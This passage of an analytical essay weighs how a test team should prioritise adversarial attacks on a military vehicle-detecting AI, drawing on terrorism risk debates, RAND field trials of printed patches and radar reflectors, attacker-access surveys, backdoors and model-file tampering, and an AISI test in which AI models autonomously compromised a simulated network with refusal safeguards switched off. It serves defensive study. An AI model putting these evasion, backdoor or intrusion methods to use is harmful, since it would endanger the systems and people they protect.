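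A stronger trial would have asked the specialists to rank the attacks before they saw FRAME's list, or mixed in some randomly ordered lists to see whether they noticed. Even then, it would have tested only whether the specialists agreed with FRAME. The trials don't show that FRAME can predict what an attacker will do, because nobody compared the rankings with attacks that later happened. FRAME wasn't built to make that prediction, since it includes no estimate of whether the attacker will try.

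In a further demonstration, Shapira and colleagues recalculated the review-scoring results as if the developers had retrained the model to resist evasion. They multiplied each evasion attack's old score by its success rate after retraining, 30 percent. The higher score fell from 5.984 to 1.795, and both evasion attacks dropped below three others. But the old score already included a success rate, so the new one counts success twice. If the top attack had worked 60 percent of the time before retraining, its risk would only have halved, to about 2.99, and it would still rank first.

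The other three scores stayed the same, even though an adaptive attacker who could no longer fool the model would try something else, which NIST calls "threat shifting". A team that scores its list once a year won't notice the change until the next scoring.

### Can a defender put a probability on an enemy's choice?

Much of the argument about this comes from research on terrorism. Early bioterrorism assessments resembled the capability rule. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized these "capabilities-based" assessments for focusing on improbable worst cases and paying little or no attention to what actual adversaries were likely to do.

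In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a probabilistic assessment of bioterrorism risk. Its model covered 28 biological agents and followed an attack in stages, from a group's decision to begin to the number of casualties. Experts supplied probabilities at each stage, including for the terrorists' own decisions. The National Research Council reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised the department to fix the model's faults before basing decisions on it.

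The committee's main objection was that terrorists, unlike floods, watch a country's defences and look for gaps. It said the probability of an adversary choosing some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would describe what the terrorists want and what they can see, work out which attack would serve them best, and derive the probability from that. The committee proposed three models of this kind. It also wanted to drop the stage that estimated how often a group would begin an attack. That estimate is the first half of NIST's likelihood.

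The committee said that probability theory was suited to expressing the experts' uncertainty. Its harsh verdict rested partly on two problems unrelated to thinking adversaries: plain mathematical errors, and a disease model that needed data nobody had. The Department of Homeland Security said it would adopt the credible recommendations in later assessments.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised the formula used by several US programmes for protecting infrastructure. "Threat" is the probability of an attack and "vulnerability" is the probability that it succeeds. Cox objected, among other things, that the terms can depend on each other, which may reverse a ranking.

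Suppose a paint pattern fools the vehicle-finder only in cloudy weather, half of all days are cloudy, and the enemy moves its painted trucks only on those days. The team records that the enemy uses the pattern on 50 percent of days and that it works in 50 percent of tests, and multiplies these to get 25 percent. The pattern actually succeeds on 50 percent of days, because the enemy uses it only when it works. If the enemy uses netting on 60 percent of days, and netting works 60 percent of the time in any weather, the same formula gives 36 percent. The formula therefore ranks netting above the paint, although the paint succeeds more often.

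An analyst can handle this case by asking how often the pattern works on the days when the enemy uses it. But a test team normally chooses its own test days, so it measures the wrong rate unless someone has told it when the enemy tends to use the pattern.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They considered expected harm "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows at the time. On this view, forecasting a terrorist attack isn't fundamentally different from forecasting the failure of a machine. This answers part of the criticism, because an analyst who gives a paint attack a 20 percent chance is describing his or her own uncertainty, not claiming that the enemy chooses at random.

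Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the enemy may have different information. In their simplest example, an attacker finds out how the defender has ranked five attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and chooses the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned it. A test team can largely avoid this problem by keeping its ranking secret.

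Secrecy doesn't help in their other example, where an attacker can strike one of two targets, say two ports. Both sides know that plan A, against one port, has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B, against the other, has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so the obvious choice is to protect its target heavily.

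Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60 percent chance, the attacker uses B. Otherwise it switches to A, which has a 30 percent chance of working. Protecting B heavily, the obvious choice, now saves fewer lives on average than protecting both lightly (540,000 versus 576,000), even though the defender's original estimates were correct.

An enemy that has captured a copy of the vehicle-finder is in much the same position. It can try a paint pattern on the copy and, if the pattern fails, go back to netting without the team ever learning that the enemy considered paint. The team's estimate of how often paint works is an average over all the patterns the team could think of, so it is weak evidence about the one pattern the enemy decides to use.

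The example is less damaging to Ezell and colleagues than it looks, because an analyst who knew about the attacker's research would give B a 60 percent chance and A 40 percent, and ordinary expected-value arithmetic would then lead to the right choice. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but object that they usually don't. Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that nobody can take account of knowledge they don't have.

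When the defender can't tell what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend considering every probability consistent with the evidence and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the two ports, that means protecting both. This is close to the capability rule, and Brown and Cox approve of military studies that examine the worst attacks an adversary is capable of.

By their own figures, their advice saves fewer lives if the attacker can't do any research. The attacker then attacks B, and light protection at both ports saves 480,000 lives on average instead of 540,000. Protecting both therefore saves 60,000 fewer lives if the attacker is ignorant and 36,000 more if it is well informed. It saves more lives on average only if the defender thinks the attacker is more than 62.5 percent likely to be able to do the research. A defender who wants to save the most lives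 on average therefore still has to estimate how likely the enemy is to have a capability, even after giving up on estimating how likely it is to choose a particular attack.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work as evidence that expert forecasts of political events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military research project on predicting crises, which aimed for 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox then quoted an evaluation of that project, according to which a crude model based mostly on recent history could come close to the target, but a model that only repeats the past fails to predict when any conflict will start or end.

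If the enemy used netting last week, a test team can forecast that it will use netting again next week. That forecast will usually be right, and it is good enough for deciding whether to keep testing netting, but it will be wrong in the week the enemy changes to something else.

### Working out the enemy's best reply

In the 2008 paper, quoted by SecurityInfoWatch, Cox suggested an alternative to the formula. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. A test team could choose tests the same way, provided the developers fix what the tests reveal.

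Suppose paint fools the vehicle-finder 60 percent of the time, netting 40 percent and decoys 35 percent, and each would help the enemy equally if it worked. The enemy currently uses paint. If the team spends its whole budget testing paint, the developers cut paint's success rate to 20 percent. If the team divides the budget between paint and netting, they cut paint's rate to 35 percent and netting's to 30 percent.

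The first plan is much better if the enemy stays with paint, but an enemy that notices the change will switch to netting and succeed 40 percent of the time. Under the second plan, the enemy can succeed at most 35 percent of the time. The team doesn't have to guess the probability of each attack, but it does have to know what the enemy wants and which attacks it can use.

It also needs an estimate of how quickly the enemy learns. An army that has painted 2,000 trucks may take a year to find out that the paint no longer works and replace it. During that year the first plan is better, because the enemy succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

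## Which attacks that work in the laboratory would work in the field?

Fewer laboratory attacks would probably work in the field than the research literature suggests, at least when an enemy has to hide a vehicle without breaking into a computer. The best public evidence dates from 2022 and doesn't cover enemies who do break in. Breaking in has since become much cheaper.

### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

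In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from US military AI. One of the researchers, Lohn, had made a model label a university building as a triceratops. In their scenario, US forces search for the object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio messages. Models go through everything the sensors collect, and people check only what the models report.

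The researchers first measured how much the enemy would need to know. They trained a small classifier that sorted 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly into ten classes, then attacked it by slightly changing every pixel.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
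| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Guessing at random would be right 10 percent of the time, so even the attacker who knew the least made the model nearly useless. The pictures were only 32 pixels on a side, and the researchers warn that results may vary from case to case. Still, the results in the table fit poorly with their summary, which gives "high knowledge requirements" as one reason such attacks are hard to carry out. In this experiment, knowing less mostly meant extra work for the attacker, who had to collect and label pictures and train a substitute model to practise on.

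The second reason, that the attacks are hard to deliver, has better support. The researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of three vehicle detectors and had designed printed patches to fool them. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, the detection rate fell to nearly zero. The printed patches were much less effective. From about 100 feet, they caused the detectors to register the Jeep as two separate objects, but from higher up the camera could not resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working.

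A surveillance aircraft might be at 25,000 feet and 250 km away. The researchers concluded that at that distance the enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which could hide only things that rarely move. They added that a patch on a moving vehicle would fail even if it worked in 99 percent of video frames, because at 30 frames a second the model would still detect the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds.

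That last figure assumes that each frame is an independent chance to spot the vehicle. But neighbouring frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps could be much longer than 3.3 seconds. The football field is also an extrapolation from one drone's camera. The patch's effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and a sharper camera would show both the vehicle and the patch more clearly. To counter this, the researchers recommend that the defender run the detectors on the picture at several sizes, including one small enough that the pattern is no longer recognisable but the vehicle still is.

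The test was also small, with one vehicle at one site. Two of the detectors had not been trained for desert, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The result is good evidence that success on a computer doesn't carry over to a real vehicle, but weak evidence about how large a patch an army would need.

### Simpler tricks against radar and radio

Against radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar's signal straight back. A reflector one foot wide looks like an object of 500 square metres. With reflectors on the vehicles, the detector's score for finding and naming them fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its score recovered to 56. They also thought a reflector was a poor way to hide anything, because it makes a bright spot that may prompt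 somebody to send a camera.

An enemy with the right radio transmitter could do better by adding false information to the radar image. That might fool people as well as AI, so the enemy would have little reason to design an attack that fools only the AI.

The researchers tested radio interception with a model that identifies people by their voices. It was right 82 percent of the time on recordings in Mandarin. They compared a sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint for a person to notice, with three crude ones:

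| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Fewer sound samples per second | 32% |

Cutting the number of samples by only 10 percent did serious damage, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. An enemy could do this without knowing anything about the model.

The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was built to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. It worked every time against transcription software, and in one test it made the software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But the attack required a copy of the target model, and it failed when the researchers played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio.

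Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from AI posed less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implied, and that ordinary methods were often cheaper, more practical and more effective. Most of the measured evidence for ordinary methods comes from the voice recordings. The researchers didn't compare patches with netting, although an army seems very unlikely to choose a painted patch the size of a football field over netting.

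They expected a combination of sensors to make hiding even harder, since a printed patch does not affect radar. They also described a case where that kind of protection failed. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with three types of sensor killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. By their reading of the accident report, two of the three types failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among the sensors would have been wrong.

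The researchers reached this conclusion in 2022 and said that the risk could change. They already knew of a newer voice attack that needed only queries to the model and worked through the air in 70 to 100 percent of laboratory tests. They did not study decoys. They also left out tampering with pictures inside the military's own computers, because the enemy would first need a successful cyberattack.

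### What attackers have been caught doing

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines what attackers do in practice. Most published evasion attacks rely on a gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to each part of an input would most increase the model's error. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case in which an attacker had used a gradient.

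They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small number of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

This is useful evidence about criminals, but the sample contains only pages that the model classified with low confidence. A very good attack would make the model classify a fake page as harmless with high confidence, so people would never check it.

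The researchers also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers argue that an attacker picks whichever method will do the job with the fewest resources, and that this is rarely elaborate mathematics. A defender who accepts this has a good reason to use the likelihood rule. But the study's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is stronger than its conclusion. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude of this claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

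An attacker doesn't need gradients to attack a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best, and repeats. The reasons criminals avoid gradients also may not apply to armies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders on networks, calls gradient-based attacks impractical partly because a real attacker has no access to the inside of a deployed model. An army that has recovered a crashed drone may have that access.

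An industry survey helps show how often outsiders have the access that these attacks need. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach.

| Attack | Share of respondents whose system gives outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Evasion with a copy of the model | 4.1% |
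| Backdoor through the training data | 4.7% |
| Evasion without a copy of the model | 34.6% |
| Copying the model by querying it | 35.3% |

The researchers found that all the attacks they considered were possible somewhere, but that academic papers often assumed the attacker had more access than was realistic. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, a level of access that was rare in the survey. In most papers on evasion without a copy of the model, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of respondents allowed a number in that range, because companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

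The backdoor figure is probably too low. Of the respondents, 48.1 percent started from a model that somebody else had trained, which could already contain a backdoor. Many of those who kept their training data closed to outsiders had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand.

The survey covers industry, and an enemy doesn't need permission to submit pictures to the vehicle-finder as it might with a company's model, because it can drive a truck under the drone. The enemy doesn't see the boxes the model draws, although it may notice which trucks get bombed. The survey also covers only the access that respondents knew about, and someone who breaks in doesn't need permission either. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be higher.

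### Breaking in instead

Michael Smith and Joe Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are "often more practical to achieve" than mathematical ones (*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025). An intruder can edit the model's parameters, slow the system down or flood it with false alarms. Smith and Ingram cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this comparison rather than measurements of their own.

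Attackers have reached AI developers before. In late 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The standard installer chose the malicious package by default, and the package stole usernames and files. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face, which exploited a weakness that lets a model file run an attacker's code when someone opens it. The PyTorch package isn't known to have altered anyone's model, but a program that can read a developer's files can often change them too.

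Smith and Ingram qualify their claim with "assuming cyber access". RAND left such attacks out because they depend on the same condition. An enemy already inside the network can easily change a picture, so the difficulty of the attack depends on how hard it is to get inside and move around.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence that part of this now takes very little human effort. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network's builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no weak route for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs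 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The best result in April was on a much easier network with a planted route, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that a person would take 20 hours to get through it.

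Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect started as intruders with a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

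The test is strong evidence about moving through a network once inside, and weaker evidence about getting in from outside. It doesn't measure whether the models could avoid being noticed. A military network that handles drone pictures may have no internet connection, and should have people watching it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult class, which is another reason for caution.

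Suppose an attempt on a well-defended network costs the same $168 but succeeds only once in 100 tries. A success then costs $16,800 in computing, which is trivial for an army. The 99 failures should limit the enemy more, because each gives the defenders a chance to notice. Watching the network therefore becomes more important as attempts get cheaper.

An enemy probably couldn't rent GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but it might soon be able to download a similar model and remove the safeguards itself. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the leading ones in cyber skills. AISI later found smaller gaps, but cautioned that this didn't predict whether downloadable models would match the leading models' most recent jumps.

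AI models that can do security research make adversary tiers a less stable guide. The Defense Science Board put attackers who could discover new weaknesses in a higher tier than those who used known ones. According to AISI, both Astra models carried out original security research and built their own tools. A militia that can run such a model may have skills that the board expected only from trained teams, though it still wouldn't have spies or insiders to bribe.

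### What a cheap break-in would change

Easy intrusion would be enough for some attacks on the vehicle-finder, but others would still depend on real vehicles.

| Attack | What a break-in provides | What the enemy still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altering pictures before the model gets them | The ability to change pixels directly | Access that lasts as long as the attack |
| Deleting boxes before the analyst sees them | The whole attack | Access that lasts as long as the attack |
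| Backdoor | A way to alter the training data or model file without a bribed labeller | The trigger, painted on real vehicles |
| Recovering training pictures | A copy of the model without a captured drone | Computing time |
| Paint pattern | A copy of the model to practise on | Paint, and a pattern that works at a distance |
| Netting | Nothing | Netting |

RAND gave two reasons why hiding objects from AI may not work in the field. The enemy needs to know a lot, and the attack is hard to deliver. Stealing the model solves the first problem for an enemy using a paint pattern, but not the second, because the camera may still be too far away to see the pattern. An enemy that can alter pictures inside the network faces neither problem, so RAND's digital patches, which reduced detection almost to zero, are a better guide to that attack than its printed ones.

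The assessment of the backdoor changes most. The team ruled it out earlier because it required bribing a labeller, but an intruder who can alter the labels or the model file remotely doesn't need a labeller's help. The backdoor may therefore become the most damaging attack available to the intruder, unless the developers work on a closed network.

Captured equipment is valuable to an enemy that can't reach the developers' network, because the enemy may be able to recover the model from a crashed drone. This requires the model to run on the drone. If it runs at a ground station, the enemy can recover only the camera and perhaps some pictures from the wreck.

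An enemy inside the network may have reason to attack the model even though, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, it could also launch more destructive attacks. If it shuts the system down, the analysts know at once that something is wrong and look for the trucks another way, whereas if it makes the model miss one type of truck, they may go on trusting the results for weeks. An enemy planning a single large operation might prefer the shutdown, but one that has to move supplies every night would probably prefer to make the model miss its trucks.

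### Has anyone attacked a military model?

No confirmed case of an enemy defeating a fielded military model with a specially designed attack appears to be public. The nearest may be Russia's practice of laying car tyres over parked bombers, which satellite pictures showed in 2023. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. It isn't publicly known whether the tyres ever caused a missile to miss. If they did, that would support the arguments of both RAND and Apruzzese and colleagues, since old tyres are cheap and using them doesn't require calculating gradients.

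Public field tests are scarce too. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the SABER programme to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. Its results would be the kind of evidence a test team would most like to have, but none seem to be public yet.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A military may not notice an attack, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep it secret. When the vehicle-finder misses a truck, the analyst sees no box on the road, just as when the road is empty. RAND similarly argued that attacks that hide things are hard to detect because they are meant to go unnoticed.

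The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no enemy has used such an attack. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one has, and a 10 percent chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing then lowers the 30 percent only to about 28 percent. If the public had a 90 percent chance of hearing about it, hearing nothing would lower the 30 percent to about 4 percent. The starting figures are invented, but war is closer to the first case than to the second, which is more like phishing, where companies collect thousands of examples a month.

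An enemy may also be saving its attack. RAND noted that defenders can usually retrain a model against an attack once they discover it, so the enemy may get to use it only once. A sensible enemy would then keep a good pattern or backdoor for an important day, and no such attack would appear in the record until then. Netting is different because it remains useful after everybody knows about it.

Even when no attacks are reported because none are happening, that can change quickly. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Nine weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked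 rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The centre added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new abilities but made attacks faster and cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted the methods, but that doesn't help a team that had estimated the number of attacks from the summer's record.

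## When do the two rules choose different tests, and which does better?

The two rules choose different tests when the most damaging attacks are unlikely or expensive to test. The likelihood rule then does better against an enemy that keeps to its habits, while the capability rule does better against one that finds out what the team has fixed and uses the most damaging attack left unfixed. In the invented example that follows, the capability rule does better once the chance that the enemy adapts in this way passes about 29 percent. That figure depends heavily on the budget, how well the fixes work and how much the enemy can see.

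### The rules as formulas

A ranking of attacks is enough if every test costs the same. Usually some tests cost much more than others, so the team has to choose a set that fits the budget. Let pᵢ be the likelihood of attack *i*, Lᵢ the loss it would cause and cᵢ the cost of testing it. Let xᵢ be 1 if the team tests the attack and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose for now that testing an attack always leads to a fix that completely prevents its harm.

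Under the likelihood rule, the team minimises the expected remaining loss:

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ (1 − xᵢ)

Under the capability rule, it minimises the worst remaining loss among the attacks within the adversary's reach:

max Lᵢ (1 − xᵢ)

In both cases the total cost, Σ cᵢ xᵢ, must stay within the budget. If several sets of tests leave the same worst loss, we assume that a team using the capability rule chooses the one with the lowest expected loss.

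The enemy is able to carry out any of these four attacks on the vehicle-finder. Each likelihood is the chance that the enemy makes that attack its main one in the coming year. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that it uses none of them.

| Attack | Likelihood | Loss | Likelihood × loss | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Printed patch | 0.15 | 40 | 6 | 1 |
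| Patch built from a captured model | 0.05 | 70 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Tampering with the model file | 0.10 | 90 | 9 | 2 |

With a budget of 4 units, three sets of tests use all the money:

| Tests | Attacks left | Expected remaining loss | Worst remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, printed patch, tampering | Captured-model patch | 3.5 | 70 |
| Camouflage, printed patch, captured-model patch | Tampering | 9 | 90 |
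| Captured-model patch, tampering | Camouflage, printed patch | 16 | 40 |

A team using the likelihood rule chooses the top row, and a team using the capability rule chooses the bottom row. Both test tampering, which is damaging and fairly likely. They differ only in how they use the other 2 units, which can cover either two tests of common attacks or one test of a rare attack.

If the likelihoods are right and don't change, the likelihood rule does better, with an expected loss of 3.5 compared with 16 for the capability rule. The capability rule does better if the enemy learns what the team has fixed and is certain to mount the worst attack left. Its loss is then 40, compared with 70 for the likelihood rule.

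### How likely does adaptation have to be?

The team probably doesn't know whether the enemy will adapt. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, combined the two cases in a model of a government protecting cities from terrorists. If *q* is the chance that the attacker adapts, the expected loss is

q × worst remaining loss + (1 − q) × expected remaining loss.

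For the likelihood rule's tests, this comes to 70q + 3.5(1 − q), or 3.5 + 66.5q. For the capability rule's tests, it is 40q + 16(1 − q), or 16 + 24q. The two are equal when

3.5 + 66.5q = 16 + 24q
42.5q = 12.5
q ≈ 0.29.

The capability rule does better when the chance that the enemy adapts is above 29 percent. The likelihood rule saves 12.5 more than the capability rule if the enemy doesn't adapt, and the capability rule saves 30 more if the enemy does, so the threshold is 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 30). A team can repeat the calculation with its own figures.

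With 5 units, a team using the capability rule adds the printed patch and leaves only camouflage untested. Its expected loss is then 20q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 10q. A team using the likelihood rule can't use the extra unit, because the one test it skipped needs 2, so its expected loss stays at 3.5 + 66.5q. Setting the two losses equal gives 56.5q = 6.5, so the threshold falls to about 12 percent.

Near that threshold, though, neither rule chooses the best tests. A mixed selection of camouflage, the captured-model patch and tampering also takes 5 units. It leaves the printed patch untested, for an expected loss of 40q + 6(1 − q), or 6 + 34q. This is lower than the loss under either rule when the chance of adaptation is between about 8 and 17 percent. A team that minimises Shan and Zhuang's combined formula directly will find such selections, and by that measure it can never do worse than a team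 that commits to one rule.

The thresholds are less exact than they look. If the captured-model patch would cause a loss of 50 instead of 70, the 4-unit threshold rises from 29 to 57 percent. If the likelihood of camouflage is 0.30 instead of 0.50, it drops to 22 percent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Adopting 29 percent as a test programme's official threshold would be an example of this.

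Shan and Zhuang's results favour planning for an adaptive attacker. They divided a budget of $675 million among 47 American urban areas and compared the losses from treating the attacker as fully adaptive when it might not be with those from treating it as fixed when it might adapt. In their main cases, assuming an adaptive attacker led to smaller losses as long as the chance of a fixed attacker was below 73 percent. This threshold never fell below 58 percent when they varied the budget between zero and $2 billion, but it was under 50 percent in some extreme cases they found in other tests.

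This gives the capability rule some support, but the result may not carry over to military AI. In those main cases, the fixed attacker struck the most valuable cities, which a government worried about an adaptive attacker would protect anyway. In the vehicle-finder example, the enemy usually uses camouflage, the least damaging attack on the list. Preparing for the worst attack therefore gives the team no protection against the one it usually faces, so the mistake does more harm than in the city cases.

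### What an adaptive enemy would do

An adaptive enemy may have different aims from the one assumed so far, which always chooses the attack that the defender would like least. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who sees the defences but whose preferences the defender can only guess. A terrorist group might prefer a famous monument to a target whose loss would do more economic damage. Similarly, an army that has to move supplies every night may have little use for a spectacular attack that works only once.

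Suppose an adaptive enemy uses the easiest attack that still works. After the likelihood rule's tests, only the captured-model patch still works, so the enemy builds one and causes a loss of 70. After the capability rule's tests, camouflage still works, so the enemy keeps using it and causes a loss of 20. Under this assumption, the threshold drops from 29 to 20 percent.

Fixing camouflage did some harm in this case because it pushed the enemy toward something worse. Bier found the same effect in her model, where a defender can make a minor target "too secure" and deflect attacks to more valuable ones. She suggests that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defence is working. A commander may find that hard to accept when trucks go unseen under netting, and it holds only if the enemy would have made the effort to build the patch once camouflage stopped working.

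An enemy may also respond only partly to what it sees. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019) uses a model in which a single number measures how closely the attacker follows its own interest. At zero the attacker picks targets at random, and as the number rises the attacker comes closer to always picking the best one. If an enemy picked at random among the four attacks, including those the team had fixed, the average loss would be 17.5 after the likelihood rule's tests and 15 after the capability rule's. The capability rule's tests also do better at every higher setting. But this result depends on treating an unresponsive enemy as a random one. A real army that ignores the defence probably keeps doing what it has always done, and the likelihood rule does well against an enemy like that.

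Records of past attacks can also mislead the team about what will happen when the enemy switches to a different attack. In an invented example by Brown and Cox, attack A has worked 46 percent of the time and attack B 11 percent, so A looks like the weakness to fix. But A's rate is higher only because elite attackers made most of the attempts at A, while ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, and ordinary attackers 5 percent with A and 10 percent with B. A defender who fixes A and drives everyone to B will therefore roughly double each group's success rate.

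A patient enemy could deliberately exploit the defender's records of past attacks. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks that repeatedly deceives a defender who relies on past observations. The defender's avoidable losses keep growing in proportion to the length of the contest, even as it gathers more observations. The sequence is a mathematical worst case, and few armies would choose their camouflage to distort the defender's records.

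### Choosing without a probability of adaptation

A team that can't estimate *q* at all can use minimax regret. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. The team works out the largest regret for each set of tests and picks the set whose largest regret is smallest.

| Tests | Regret if the enemy keeps its habits | Regret if the enemy adapts | Largest regret |
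|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, printed patch, tampering | 0 | 70 − 40 = 30 | 30 |
| Captured-model patch, tampering | 16 − 3.5 = 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

Minimax regret favours the capability rule's tests because their largest regret is 12.5, compared with 30 for the threat rule's tests. The 29 percent threshold came from the same two numbers. With two choices and two possible kinds of enemy, minimax regret favours the capability rule whenever that threshold is below 50 percent, so it leads to the same decision as assuming a 50 percent chance that the enemy adapts. If a team is fairly sure its enemy is slow to learn, minimax regret does not use that information.

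Minimax regret doesn't always favour preparing for the worst. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a disaster in which every available decision turns out badly. A planner who minimises the worst-case loss, rather than regret, will choose whatever helps slightly in the disaster, even if it means giving up large gains in other scenarios.

Suppose testing for tampering reduces the loss only from 90 to 85, because the developers have no good fix. Under the capability rule, the team still spends 2 of its 4 units there, since 85 is better than 90. If the team skips tampering and tests everything else, its largest regret, calculated separately for each attack, is 5, because testing could not have reduced the tampering loss below 85. If it instead tests the captured-model patch and tampering, its largest regret is 40, the loss from an untested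 printed patch. Minimax regret therefore favours skipping tampering, and the likelihood rule leads to the same tests.

A flaw in the method is that adding a plan the team rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose plan A leaves a loss of 4 if the enemy keeps its habits and 30 if it adapts, and plan B leaves 16 and 20. The largest regrets are 10 for A and 12 for B, so the team chooses A. If the team then considers plan C, which leaves 40 and 15, it rejects C because its largest regret is 36. But C is the best plan against an enemy that adapts, so A's largest regret rises to 15 while B's stays at 12, and the team switches to B.

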